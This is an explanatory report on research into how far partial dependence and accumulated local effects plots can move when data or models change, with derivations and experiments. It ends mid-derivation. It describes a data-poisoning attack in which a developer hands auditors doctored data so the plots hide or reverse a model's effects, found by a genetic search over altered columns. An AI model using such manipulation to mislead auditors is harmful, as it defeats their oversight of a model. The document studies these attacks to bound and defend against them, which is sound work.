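# Hubert Baniecki on the Robustness of Partial Dependence and Accumulated Local Effects Plots

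## What the plots compute, and the attack that raised the question

A feature effect is a curve that shows how a machine-learning model's average prediction varies with one of its inputs. Analysts draw these curves mostly for models of tabular data, where each row describes one case, such as a patient, and each column holds one feature, such as age or blood pressure. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees can combine dozens of features in ways that nobody can work out from its parameters. The curve shows part of that behaviour in a form a doctor or an auditor can read, such as predicted risk plotted against age, with the other features averaged out.

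The two best-known versions are the partial dependence (PD) plot, from 2001, and the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, from 2016. Both remain in standard use. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues compare explanation libraries in *Effector* (2024). Their comparison, which they last checked in July 2026, lists PD plots in scikit-learn and most of the other libraries, and ALE plots in several.

Each plot is computed from a model and a dataset, and changing either can change the curve. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* examines how large such changes can get. Hubert Baniecki, then a doctoral student at the University of Warsaw, wrote the paper with Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl of LMU Munich and Przemysław Biecek of both the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology. They presented it in September 2024 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference.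 They took up the question partly because scientists now draw conclusions from these plots, for instance about the effect of cholesterol on heart disease or of aridity on flood trends.

### Three ways to average

Write $f$ for the model, $x_s$ for the feature of interest and $x_{\bar s}$ for all the other features together. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed to fix $x_s$ at a value and average the model's output over the marginal distribution of the other features, that is, the distribution they have in the data as a whole:

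$$\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_s,X_{\bar s})\big]=\int f(x_s,x_{\bar s})\,p(x_{\bar s})\,dx_{\bar s}.$$

With a dataset of $n$ rows, the estimate is a plain mean:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_s(x_s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_s,x_{\bar s}^{(i)}\big).$$

The height of the curve at age 50 is the model's average prediction when the age in every row is set to 50 and the other columns are left unchanged. Computing this average for other ages gives the rest of the curve.

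Conditional dependence (CD), also known as a marginal plot, is the same average taken only over cases in which the feature really is near the value in question:

$$\mathrm{CD}_s(x_s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_s,X_{\bar s})\mid X_s=x_s\big],\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CD}}_s(x_s)=\frac{1}{|N(x_s)|}\sum_{i\in N(x_s)} f\big(x_s,x_{\bar s}^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $N(x_s)$ is the set of rows whose value of the feature is close to $x_s$. Friedman considered this version but preferred the marginal one because a conditional average mixes the model's dependence on $x_s$ with any associations between $x_s$ and the other features. If the model is a sum of one term in $x_s$ and another in the remaining features, PD recovers the first term up to a constant, but CD generally does not unless the features are independent.

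But PD has a weakness of its own when features are correlated. Apley (2016; journal version with Zhu, 2020) showed this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, using 200 artificial data points scattered closely around the line $x_2=x_1$. Computing PD at $x_1=0.3$ requires pairing 0.3 with every value of $x_2$ in the data, and most of those pairs lie far from any training point. Apley set the true response to $x_1+x_2^2$ and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. For small $x_1$, the PD curve was much too high because the tree's predictions were badly off in a corner of the plane with no data.

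CD doesn't evaluate the model in the empty corner, but it still fails to separate the effects of the two features in this example. The CD curve for $x_1$ is $x_1+\mathbb{E}[X_2^2\mid X_1=x_1]$, so it includes the quadratic effect of $x_2$, and the CD plots of the two features look nearly alike.

Apley's remedy was to average slopes instead of predictions. ALE takes the model's local slope in $x_s$, averages it over the cases that really lie nearby, and adds up these averages from the lowest value of the feature:

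$$\mathrm{ALE}_s(x_s)=\int_{x_{\min,s}}^{x_s}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(z,X_{\bar s})}{\partial z}\,\Big|\,X_s=z\right]dz.$$

The estimator cuts the range of the feature into bins with edges $z^0<z^1<\dots$ and replaces the slope with a difference across each bin:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_s(x_s)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_s)}\frac{1}{|B(k)|}\sum_{i\in B(k)}\Big[f\big(z^k,x_{\bar s}^{(i)}\big)-f\big(z^{k-1},x_{\bar s}^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

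where $B(k)$ holds the rows that fall in bin $k$, and $k(x_s)$ is the bin that contains $x_s$. Each row thus enters twice, once with its feature moved to the upper edge of its bin and once with it moved to the lower edge. In Apley's example the difference is $(z^k+x_2^2)-(z^{k-1}+x_2^2)=z^k-z^{k-1}$. The other feature cancels, and what accumulates is the correct straight line. The sum fixes the curve only up to a constant, so in practice one shifts it afterwards, either to have mean zero or to sit around the model's mean prediction.

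When Apley added noise to the response and fitted neural networks to 50 fresh samples, the ALE curves stayed close to the truth every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs less computation. It takes two model evaluations per row, however fine the bins, while PD takes one per row for every grid point, so PD with 50 grid points takes 25 times as many evaluations as ALE.

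### A product and a sum

The following example is this text's own. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Fixing $x_1$ and averaging over the data gives

$$\mathrm{PD}_1(x_1)=x_1\cdot\overline{x_2},$$

a straight line whose slope is the mean of $x_2$. Suppose the dataset has three rows, with $x_2$ equal to −1, 0 and 2. The mean is 1/3 and the line rises. Now replace these values with −2, −1 and 0. The mean is −1 and the line falls. Nobody has touched the model, or the $x_1$ column, yet a reader of the first plot would conclude that raising $x_1$ raises the prediction, and a reader of the second plot would conclude the opposite.

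For a model that adds its inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, the same replacement changes the PD curve from $x_1+1/3$ to $x_1-1$. The curve drops by 4/3 everywhere and keeps its slope.

The product, unlike the sum, contains an interaction, which means that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Raising $x_1$ raises the product when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative, so the plot depends on which kind of row is more common or more extreme. In the sum, $x_1$ has the same effect in every row. For any model of the form $g(x_1)+h(x_{\bar s})$, the PD curve is $g(x_1)$ plus a constant, and the data determine only the constant. Altering the other columns can therefore shift the whole curve up or down, but it can change the curve's shape only if the model has interactions.

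ALE behaves in much the same way. In the sum, the slope in $x_1$ is 1 in every row, so the replacement does not change the ALE curve before centring. In the product, the slope is $x_2$, so ALE is as vulnerable as PD.

Apley instead used the product function to compare PD and ALE plots. If both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the PD curve of $x_1$ is flat at zero and the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2-1)$. Apley thought it unclear which is more meaningful, and advised against interpreting either without looking at the interaction itself. So with strong interactions, the plots can disagree even when nobody has tampered with the data.

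Replacing the $x_2$ values is a data perturbation, which changes the dataset used to compute the plot but not the model. A data perturbation chosen to change the result is called data poisoning. Elsewhere in computer security, the term usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here the model is already trained. A model perturbation changes the model but not the dataset.

One measure of the size of a data perturbation is the total variation distance, half the area between the old and new probability densities:

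$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,p')=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-p'(x)|\,dx.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For the lists above, it is computed by summing differences in probability instead. The lists share the values −1 and 0 and differ only in that −2 replaces 2, so the distance is 1/3. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a model is the largest rate at which its output can change with its input, so $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for every pair of inputs. ALE adds up slopes, and $L$ limits how large those slopes can be.

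### The poisoning attack

One can reverse a PD curve by hand with three rows and a known formula. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) set out to show that someone can do the same deliberately with real data and trained models. They posted the paper as a preprint in May 2021 and published it at ECML PKDD in 2022. In their main scenario, a developer who wants to hide something about a model gives an auditor the genuine model and a doctored dataset. The auditor computes PD plots from the two and sees the curve the developer intended. A researcher could mislead the readers of a study in the same way.

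They used an automated search for two purposes. In a targeted attack, the aim is to find a dataset whose PD curve is as close as possible to a curve chosen in advance. In a robustness check, the aim is to move the curve as far as possible from the original. One version of the search uses only the model's predictions, so it works with any kind of model. A faster version requires gradients and suits neural networks. Neither changes the column of the plotted feature, just as the $x_1$ column stayed the same in the example above.

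The most striking results concern a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, that predicts heart attacks from 13 patient features. One poisoned version of the dataset produced a PD curve in which the prediction appeared to rise with age, and another produced one in which it appeared to fall. In each case the search had altered two other columns and left ten unchanged. Baniecki and colleagues measured how much the data had changed with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and never exceeds 1. The mean distance over the variables was 0.027 for the rising curve and 0.021 for the falling one. They then turned to sex, assuming the model should not use it. One poisoned dataset hid the effect of sex, with an average prediction of about 0.5 for both men and women, and another made the model look suspect. The mean distances were 0.026 and 0.023,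 respectively.

These seemingly tiny distances are means over variables, so they can hide a larger shift in the two or three columns that the search altered. They also compare one column at a time, so they don't measure whether the new values still go together as they would in real patients. An auditor who glances at histograms could well miss the change, but might notice it by looking for implausible combinations of blood pressure and heart rate.

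How far a curve moved depended on the model. The robustness check on the heart data measured the mean squared distance between the original and altered curves, in millionths. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, this score rose from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. For random forests, which average trees grown separately, it fell from 62 to 13 over the same range. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the contrast to the trade-off between bias and variance. More trees make a forest's average steadier, whereas each tree added to a boosted model fits what the earlier ones missed.

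Even for the largest boosted model, the typical displacement is under two percentage points on a prediction scale from 0 to 1. This figure comes from taking the square root of the model's score, 321 millionths, which is about 0.018. The conversion is not in the paper. A better search might have found larger displacements.

Larger neural networks were also generally easier to fool. On the heart data, the score rose from 11 for a network with one layer of 8 neurons to 134 for one with three layers of 128. But a single layer of 128 neurons scored only 6, so depth seems to have mattered more than width. Adding columns of pure noise before training also tended to make networks easier to fool. Eight such columns raised the score of a network with two layers of 32 neurons from 32 to 125. This fits the point about interactions, since a larger model with more inputs can learn more of them, whether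 or not they are real.

In most of the models Baniecki and colleagues tested, a search that simply maximized the distance between the old and new curves mostly moved the whole curve up or down, in effect by changing the mean prediction, and hardly changed its shape. To change the shape, they had to centre both curves by subtracting each one's mean. A PD curve is evidently easier to shift vertically than to bend, and a measure of robustness that does not separate level from shape will count a harmless shift and a reversed trend as the same kind of failure.

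The main limitation, which the authors state, is that their scenario assumes an auditor without access to the original data. An auditor who holds an independent sample can recompute the plot and compare. They did not study how easy the poisoning is to detect, and they held categorical features fixed. Their two datasets, one artificial and one medical, were small, but they replied that in practice people often estimate such plots from 100 to 1,000 rows.

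They nevertheless conclude firmly that malicious changes to the data can bend and shift PD plots, that models with low variance resist this, and that PD should not be used at all to explain very complex models. They add that explanations of black-box models may themselves be black boxes, and recommend that practitioners run the robustness check several times on their own models because it can produce two opposite curves. Two small datasets are not enough to support the advice against PD for complex models. There is much better support for the claim that the data behind a PD plot deserve as much scrutiny as the model.

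### From attacks to limits

The 2024 paper grew out of a programme of such attacks. ARES ("Attack-resistant Explanations"), a grant from Poland's National Science Centre with Biecek as principal investigator, funded the work. The grant runs from 2022 to 2026, according to *Research grants*, the funding page of Biecek's group. According to the National Science Centre's project summary, *ARES*, the project aims to find weaknesses in leading explanation methods by developing attacks on them, and to introduce new explanations that withstand manipulation. The summary cites the poisoning paper as preliminary work and includes an example of an ALE plot that the group had also manipulated.

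A successful attack proves that a curve can move at least as far as the attack moved it, but it doesn't show the farthest that a change of the same size could move it. An attack may fail because the plot is robust or because the search was poor. Poisoning the data also doesn't show what happens when the model changes. In 2024, Baniecki and colleagues therefore looked for upper limits and tested trained neural networks. They asked, "How robust are global feature effect explanations to data perturbations and model perturbations?"

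## How far a plot can move when the data change

Baniecki and colleagues start from a model in which the PD curve of one feature depends only on the distribution of the other. The model has two inputs and outputs 1 when they have the same sign and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_1x_2>0].$$

They call it the XOR function, after the logical operation that tests whether two bits differ. Fix $x_1$ at any positive value. The output is then 1 in exactly those rows where $x_2$ is positive, so the PD is the probability that $x_2$ is positive. For negative $x_1$ it is the probability that $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is uniform on an interval $[a,b]$ with $a\le 0\le b$, this gives

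$$\mathrm{PD}_1(x_1)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b}{b-a} & \text{if } x_1>0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{-a}{b-a} & \text{if } x_1<0.\end{cases}$$

The paper prints the second value without its minus sign, which would make the probability negative.

On $[-1,1]$ the curve is flat at 1/2, so $x_1$ seems not to matter, although changing its sign reverses every prediction. On $[-1,3]$ the curve steps up from 1/4 to 3/4, and on $[-3,1]$ it steps down from 3/4 to 1/4. The curve's value at $x_1=1$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on $a$ and $b$. Any useful limit on how far the curve can move must therefore depend on how much the data changed.

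### A limit for PD and CD

The first result, Theorem 2 in the paper, assumes that the model's output is bounded: there is a number $B$ with $|f(x)|\le B$ for every input. For a classifier that outputs a probability, $B=1$. The assumption comes from Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, who studied explanations of single predictions. Write $p$ and $p'$ for the densities before and after the change. Then

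$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p)-\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p')\big|\le 2B\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s},\,p'_{\bar s}\big),$$

$$\big|\mathrm{CD}_s(x_s;p)-\mathrm{CD}_s(x_s;p')\big|\le 2B\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s\mid x_s},\,p'_{\bar s\mid x_s}\big).$$

The PD bound uses the marginal distribution of the other features, and the CD bound uses their distribution among cases where the plotted feature equals $x_s$.

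The proof takes three steps. The two PD values are integrals of the same function $f$ against different densities, so their difference is a single integral:

$$\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p)-\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p')=\int f(x_s,x_{\bar s})\,\big[p(x_{\bar s})-p'(x_{\bar s})\big]\,dx_{\bar s}.$$

The absolute value of an integral is at most the integral of the absolute value, and $|f|$ is at most $B$:

$$\Big|\int f\,[p-p']\,dx_{\bar s}\Big|\le\int |f|\,|p-p'|\,dx_{\bar s}\le B\int|p-p'|\,dx_{\bar s}.$$

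The last integral is the area between the two densities, which is twice the total variation distance. That gives $2B\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. For CD, the same steps work with conditional densities.

A change in the data can leave one of these distances at zero and make the other as large as possible. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that both inputs of the XOR model take only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and that $x_2=x_1$ in every row. Now flip the sign of every $x_2$. The column still holds as many 1s as −1s, so its histogram is unchanged, the marginal distance is 0, and the PD stays at 1/2. But among rows with $x_1=1$, $x_2$ was always 1 and is now always −1, so the conditional distance is 1 and the CD at $x_1=1$ falls from 1 to 0.

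Baniecki and colleagues tighten the theorem in two remarks. In Remark 1, $B$ can vary along the curve. At each $x_s$, it can be the largest possible $|f|$ with the feature fixed at that value. If a model never predicts a risk above 0.3 for 20-year-olds, the bound at age 20 is 0.6 times the distance instead of 2.

Remark 2 caps the bound, because an average of predictions cannot leave the range of the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a curve at 0.5 can therefore move by at most 0.5, however much the data change. The bound from Theorem 2 with $B=1$ is $2\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which reaches 0.5 when the distance is 0.25. At larger distances, the theorem gives no tighter limit for this curve than the 0 to 1 range itself. A curve at 0.9 can fall by up to 0.9, so the bound remains informative up to a distance of 0.45.

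### Using the range of the model

When the model predicts probabilities, the bound is twice as large as it needs to be. The argument for this is original to this report, as are the rest of this subsection and the next, but the inequality behind it is standard.

Subtract a constant $c$ from the model. Both PD values fall by $c$, because both densities integrate to 1, and the difference between them stays the same. But $B$ can shrink. If $f$ lies between $m$ and $M$, choose $c$ halfway between them. Then $|f-c|\le (M-m)/2$, and Theorem 2 applied to $f-c$ gives

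$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p)-\mathrm{PD}_s(x_s;p')\big|\le (M-m)\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s},\,p'_{\bar s}\big).$$

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same inequality for the mean of any bounded function, with a bound proportional to the function's range. If a model's output runs from $-B$ to $B$, the range is $2B$ and the bound is unchanged. If the output is a probability, the range is 1 and the bound halves, so for a curve that starts at 0.5, the bound is informative up to a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

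As in Remark 1, one can take the range of the model's output separately at each $x_s$. In the three-row example with the additive model $x_1+x_2$, the distance was 1/3 and the PD curve fell by 4/3. Over the old and new rows, $x_2$ runs from −2 to 2, so the range at any fixed $x_1$ is 4 and the range-based bound is 4/3, exactly the size of the fall. Theorem 2 with Remark 1 also gives 4/3 at $x_1=0$, but it gives 8 at $x_1=10$, where the output can be as large as 12.

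In the XOR model, let $x_2$ start out uniform on $[-1,1]$, so that the PD at $x_1=1$ is 0.5, and compare three replacements:

| New distribution of $x_2$ | Distance | Actual change in PD | Theorem 2 | Theorem 2 with Remark 2's ceiling | Range version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[-1,1.5]$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Uniform on $[-1,3]$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

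In the last row, the range version of the bound equals the plot's actual change, so no smaller multiple of the total variation distance would bound the change for every model that outputs probabilities.

In the middle row, the curve moves only half as far as the bound allows. The density on $[-1,1]$ drops from 1/2 to 1/4, so half of the total probability moves to the interval from 1 to 3. But the model responds only to the sign of $x_2$, and half of the probability that moves was already on the positive side of zero, so moving it has no effect on the curve. If one records only the sign, the probabilities of negative and positive values go from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4). The distance is then 0.25, which equals the actual change. *Partially ordered models* (2010) proves that the range inequality is always an equality when the variable has only two possible values.

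Total variation measures how much probability moves, whether or not the move changes the model's predictions. Finding out which moves change the predictions requires running the model, and anyone who has the model and both datasets can compute both curves. The bound is more useful to someone who lacks one of the datasets but can put an upper limit on how much it differs from the other. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) later extended the bounds to a distance other than total variation.

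### When the shape can change

The bounds so far apply to the height of the curve at one point. A bound on the shape follows from the same inequality. Take two values $u$ and $v$ of the feature. The rise of the PD curve from $v$ to $u$ is itself an average over the other features:

$$\mathrm{PD}_s(u)-\mathrm{PD}_s(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(X_{\bar s})\big],\qquad D(x_{\bar s})=f(u,x_{\bar s})-f(v,x_{\bar s}).$$

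The range inequality applied to $D$ gives

$$\big|\text{change in }\mathrm{PD}_s(u)-\mathrm{PD}_s(v)\big|\le \big(\max D-\min D\big)\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s},\,p'_{\bar s}\big).$$

The possible change in shape is proportional to how much the effect of moving from $v$ to $u$ varies from row to row. Without interactions, $D$ is the same in every row, so the bound is zero.

The product $x_1x_2$ has $D=(u-v)x_2$. With the same replacement of $x_2$ values as before, the range of $D$ is $4|u-v|$ and the distance is 1/3, so the bound limits the change in slope to 4/3. The slope changed by exactly that amount, from 1/3 to −1.

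How far a curve's height can move depends on the full range of the model's predictions at a point, while how far its shape can change depends only on the range of one feature's effect. The second range is much smaller in a model with weak interactions, which may help to explain why the 2022 attack shifted most curves up or down more easily than it changed their shape.

However, the condition of no interactions has to hold on the scale of the plot. Logistic regression adds up its features and then converts the sum to a probability, as in $f=1/(1+e^{-(x_1+x_2)})$. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises this probability by 0.23 when $x_2=0$ but by only 0.01 when $x_2=4$. Someone can therefore flatten the PD curve for $x_1$ by filling the dataset with high values of $x_2$, but not if the plot shows the sum instead of the probability.

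CD has no such protection. A CD curve also reflects associations between the features, so a new association can change the curve even when the model has no interactions.

### A limit for ALE

ALE averages slopes instead of predictions, so a bound on the predictions is not enough. Theorem 4 assumes instead that the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\big|\mathrm{ALE}_s(x_s;p)-\mathrm{ALE}_s(x_s;p')\big|\le 2L\,(x_s-x_{\min,s})\,\max_z d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s\mid z},\,p'_{\bar s\mid z}\big).$$

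Here $x_s-x_{\min,s}$ is the distance from the feature's lowest value to $x_s$. The last factor is the largest conditional distance over all values $z$ of the feature.

The proof follows the earlier one with an extra integral. Subtracting the two ALE values gives

$$\int_{x_{\min,s}}^{x_s}\int\frac{\partial f(z,x_{\bar s})}{\partial z}\,\big[p(x_{\bar s}\mid z)-p'(x_{\bar s}\mid z)\big]\,dx_{\bar s}\,dz.$$

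If a function is $L$-Lipschitz, the length of its gradient is at most $L$ almost everywhere. The slope in one feature is a single component of the gradient, so its size is at most $L$ too. Taking absolute values inside both integrals and replacing the slope with $L$ leaves

$$\int_{x_{\min,s}}^{x_s} 2L\cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s\mid z},\,p'_{\bar s\mid z}\big)\,dz.$$

The final step replaces the distance at each $z$ with the largest one. The integrand is then constant, so the integral equals that constant times $x_s-x_{\min,s}$.

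In Remark 3, Baniecki and colleagues note that this bound grows along the axis, while the bounds for PD and CD need not. An ALE value at age 70 is the sum of the average slopes from the lowest age up to 70, and an error in any of them carries through to the end of the curve. The bound grows to the right because the sum starts at the left, where the curve is zero by definition and cannot move. Summing from the highest value downward would make the bound grow toward the left, so its growth doesn't show that the right-hand side of an ALE plot is less reliable than the left. The proof limits the change in the rise between any two points to at most $2L$ times the gap between them times the largest distance. Centring the curve doesn't affect that rise. This reading of the theorem and the next three paragraphs are not in the paper.

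The bound from Remark 2 does not hold for ALE, although the paper states it for feature effects in general. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1-x_2+\tfrac12$, clipped to between 0 and 1, and in the data $x_1$ runs from 0 to 10 while $x_2$ stays within 0.1 of it. Every prediction on the data lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the slope in $x_1$ is 1 in every row, so the ALE curve rises to 10. ALE adds up changes in the prediction, each computed with the other features held near their current values, and the total can exceed any value the model can output.

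Theorem 4 can also be far from the true change. For an additive model, changes in the other columns cannot move the ALE curve before centring, yet the theorem still gives a positive bound. The range argument repairs this. Let $R(z)$ be the difference between the largest and smallest slopes in $x_s$ at $z$, taken over all values of the other features. Then the change is at most

$$\int_{x_{\min,s}}^{x_s} R(z)\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_{\bar s\mid z},\,p'_{\bar s\mid z}\big)\,dz.$$

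Since every slope lies between $-L$ and $L$, this never exceeds the bound in Theorem 4, and it is zero without interactions.

The gap can be very large when a model is steep in one place and flat elsewhere. If each jump in the XOR function is smoothed into a ramp of width 0.01, the slope in $x_1$ is between −100 and 100 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and $L$ is at least 100. Suppose $x_1$ runs from −1 to 1, independently of $x_2$, and the distribution of $x_2$ changes from uniform on $[-1,1]$ to uniform on $[-1,3]$, as before. Theorem 4 then gives a bound of at least $2\cdot100\cdot2\cdot0.5=200$ at the right-hand end. The integral version gives a bound of $200\cdot0.01\cdot0.5=1$, and the curve actually moves by 0.5.

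### Finding L

Applying Theorem 4 requires a value for $L$, or at least an upper bound. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that estimating $L$ "is not obvious" but say that in many cases it can be found computationally. For this they cite Scaman and Virmaux's *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), whose results are less encouraging.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. This means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An upper bound is easy to compute by multiplying the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices, since each value is the most that layer can stretch its input. This bound is usually too high because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom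 the direction the next layer stretches most, and the excess compounds with depth.

They measured the overshoot on small networks with two inputs, where a search over a fine grid approximates the true $L$ well. With four layers, the grid search gave 6.6 and the product gave 33. With ten layers, the grid search gave 17 and the product gave 19,248. Their own improved method lowered that to 2,463, which is still more than a hundred times too high and makes the bound useless. Searching for the steepest point can miss it and underestimate $L$, which invalidates the guarantee. On the ten-layer network, a randomized search found a slope of only 5.8.

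Later theory makes the obstacle look more fundamental. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that with three or more layers it is NP-hard even to approximate $L$ within any constant factor. It also shows that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no method can do essentially better in the worst case than enumerating every region on which the network is linear. The number of regions can grow like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers, $n$ neurons per hidden layer and $d$ inputs. With 3 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer and 9 inputs, that is $20^{18}$, or about $10^{23}$.

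These are worst cases, and $L$ may be much easier to compute for a particular trained network. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), mixed-integer programming can compute $L$ exactly for ReLU networks on a bounded region, but it takes much more computation than the layer-by-layer product. Networks for tabular data are often small enough that this may be worth trying.

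### Why decision trees fall outside

Theorem 4 does not apply to decision trees, because it requires a finite Lipschitz constant $L$. A tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so no finite $L$ bounds its rate of change. Baniecki and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave removing it to future work. The gap is serious for tabular data, where random forests and boosted trees are among the most common models. Theorem 2 still covers the PD and CD plots of trees, because it needs only bounded predictions.

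Tree-based models can still have ALE plots. Apley wanted the method to work for them and noted that one can extend its definition by replacing derivatives with finite differences, which the usual estimator already uses.

The same replacement yields a bound without $L$, which is again this text's own. Fix the bins, and let $R_k$ be the range, over all values of the other features, of the difference in prediction between the edges of bin $k$. Let $d_k$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features among rows in that bin. The range inequality applies in each bin, and adding up gives

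$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}_s(x_s)-\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}{}'_s(x_s)\big|\le\sum_{k=1}^{k(x_s)}R_k\,d_k.$$

If the model outputs probabilities, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so $R_k$ is at most 2. If the model is a sum of trees that each split on a single feature, it has no interactions, so every $R_k$ is zero and the uncentred curve cannot move when the data change.

The original XOR function, with its jump at zero, is a small tree of this kind with an interaction. Only the bin that contains zero contributes to its ALE curve. Crossing that bin raises the prediction by 1 in rows with positive $x_2$ and lowers it by 1 in rows with negative $x_2$, so $R_k=2$. If the distribution of $x_2$ in that bin changes from uniform on $[-1,1]$ to uniform on $[-1,3]$, the bound is $2\cdot0.5=1$, and the jump in the ALE curve grows from 0 to 0.5.

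## What happened when the data were altered in experiments

Theorem 2 limits how much a PD or CD value can change, but actual changes may be far smaller. To see how close to the limit an attacker can get, Baniecki and colleagues altered the data used to compute the plots for three neural networks. They took the trained networks and their data from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods. One network predicts whether people will repay a home-equity credit line (HELOC, 9,871 rows, 74% accuracy), and another predicts diabetes (Pima, 768 rows, 77%). The third classifies artificial data (5,000 rows, 92%).

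They chose three features for each network, one each of high, middle and low importance, and examined each curve at the feature's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 quantiles. (A fifth of the rows lie below the 0.2 quantile.) They tested both PD and CD at each of the resulting nine points per dataset, altering only the columns for the two most important features other than the plotted one.

They altered these columns in two ways and repeated each five times. The baseline was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.25, on features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The adversarial method was a genetic search like the one in the 2022 attack. It kept 100 altered copies of the dataset and, in each of 200 rounds, added noise to values, swapped entries between copies and favoured the copies that pushed the plotted value furthest towards 0 or 1. If a new value fell outside the column's range, the search replaced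 it with one drawn from the original column. This was meant to keep the altered data realistic, but it checked each column separately, so a row could still end up with a glucose level and a body-mass index that rarely occur together in real patients.

On Pima, the search drastically changed the plotted value in most cases. On the synthetic data it often had little effect, even though the prediction task is simple. PD was more robust than CD on average. Baniecki and colleagues present these results in plots, with HELOC in an appendix, and give no summary table or number for how much more robust PD was. They published their code with metadata from the runs, which may be enough for a reader to calculate it.

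The difference between the Pima and synthetic results may be due as much to the set-up as to the networks. Two altered columns are a quarter of Pima's eight features but a tenth of the synthetic data's 20. Pima also has fewer rows, so a search of fixed length has fewer values to get right. Row counts may also have favoured PD over CD, because a CD value averages only the rows near one value of the feature. The search then has to find good replacements for only a small part of the dataset, while a PD value depends on every row.

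The plots also show the upper bound from Theorem 2, capped as in Remark 2. Baniecki and colleagues note that the worst case may never occur and that their search may have missed larger changes. The true maximum lies between the largest change the search found and the bound. The range version of the bound, from the previous section, can narrow that gap.

The search attacked each point separately, trying to change the level of the curve there, so the 2024 experiment doesn't show how far one dataset can bend the curves of these networks. In an example that is not in the paper, one altered dataset raises the curve by 0.3 at the 0.2 quantile, and another lowers it by 0.3 at the 0.8 quantile. If the model has no interactions, the first dataset raises the whole curve by 0.3 and the second lowers the whole curve by 0.3. No dataset can tilt the curve, so an attacker can't turn a rising curve into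 a falling one. The 2022 attack did bend whole curves, after centring them.

The experiment also did not include ALE, so no test shows how close real changes come to the limit in Theorem 4 or whether that limit is small enough to be useful for a trained network.

### The trouble with measuring total variation

The plots show how much each value changed against the estimated total variation distance between the old and new data. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is prone to error and do not describe how they made it. The examples in this subsection are not theirs.

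The distance is defined for probability densities, but a dataset is a list of points. Two random samples of a continuous measurement will almost never share an exact value, so the distance between the two lists is 1 even if both come from the same population. Sorting the values into bins first can avoid this, but the result then depends on the bin width. Binning also fails when there are many features, because ten bins for each of 20 features make $10^{20}$ cells, and nearly every one of 1,250 rows will be the only row in its cell.

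In their later work on compression, Baniecki and colleagues call estimating the distance in many dimensions "infeasible in practice" and instead use the average of the three largest distances between single columns. This average can miss a change completely. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and in the data $x_3=x_2$, with values of −1 and 1 equally common. Flipping the sign of every $x_3$ leaves each column's histogram unchanged, so every single-column distance is 0, but the PD curve of $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.

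The search could still move most of the plotted Pima values drastically, since those changes don't depend on the distance estimate. It is uncertain how much the search altered the data to do this, and therefore how close the attack came to the theoretical limit.

Even a perfect estimate would ignore how far the points move. Changing a patient's age from 50 to 51 counts as much as changing it from 50 to 90. For a model with a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit that does take this into account is easy to derive. Pair each original row $x_{\bar s}^{(i)}$ with its altered version $x_{\bar s}'^{(i)}$. Then

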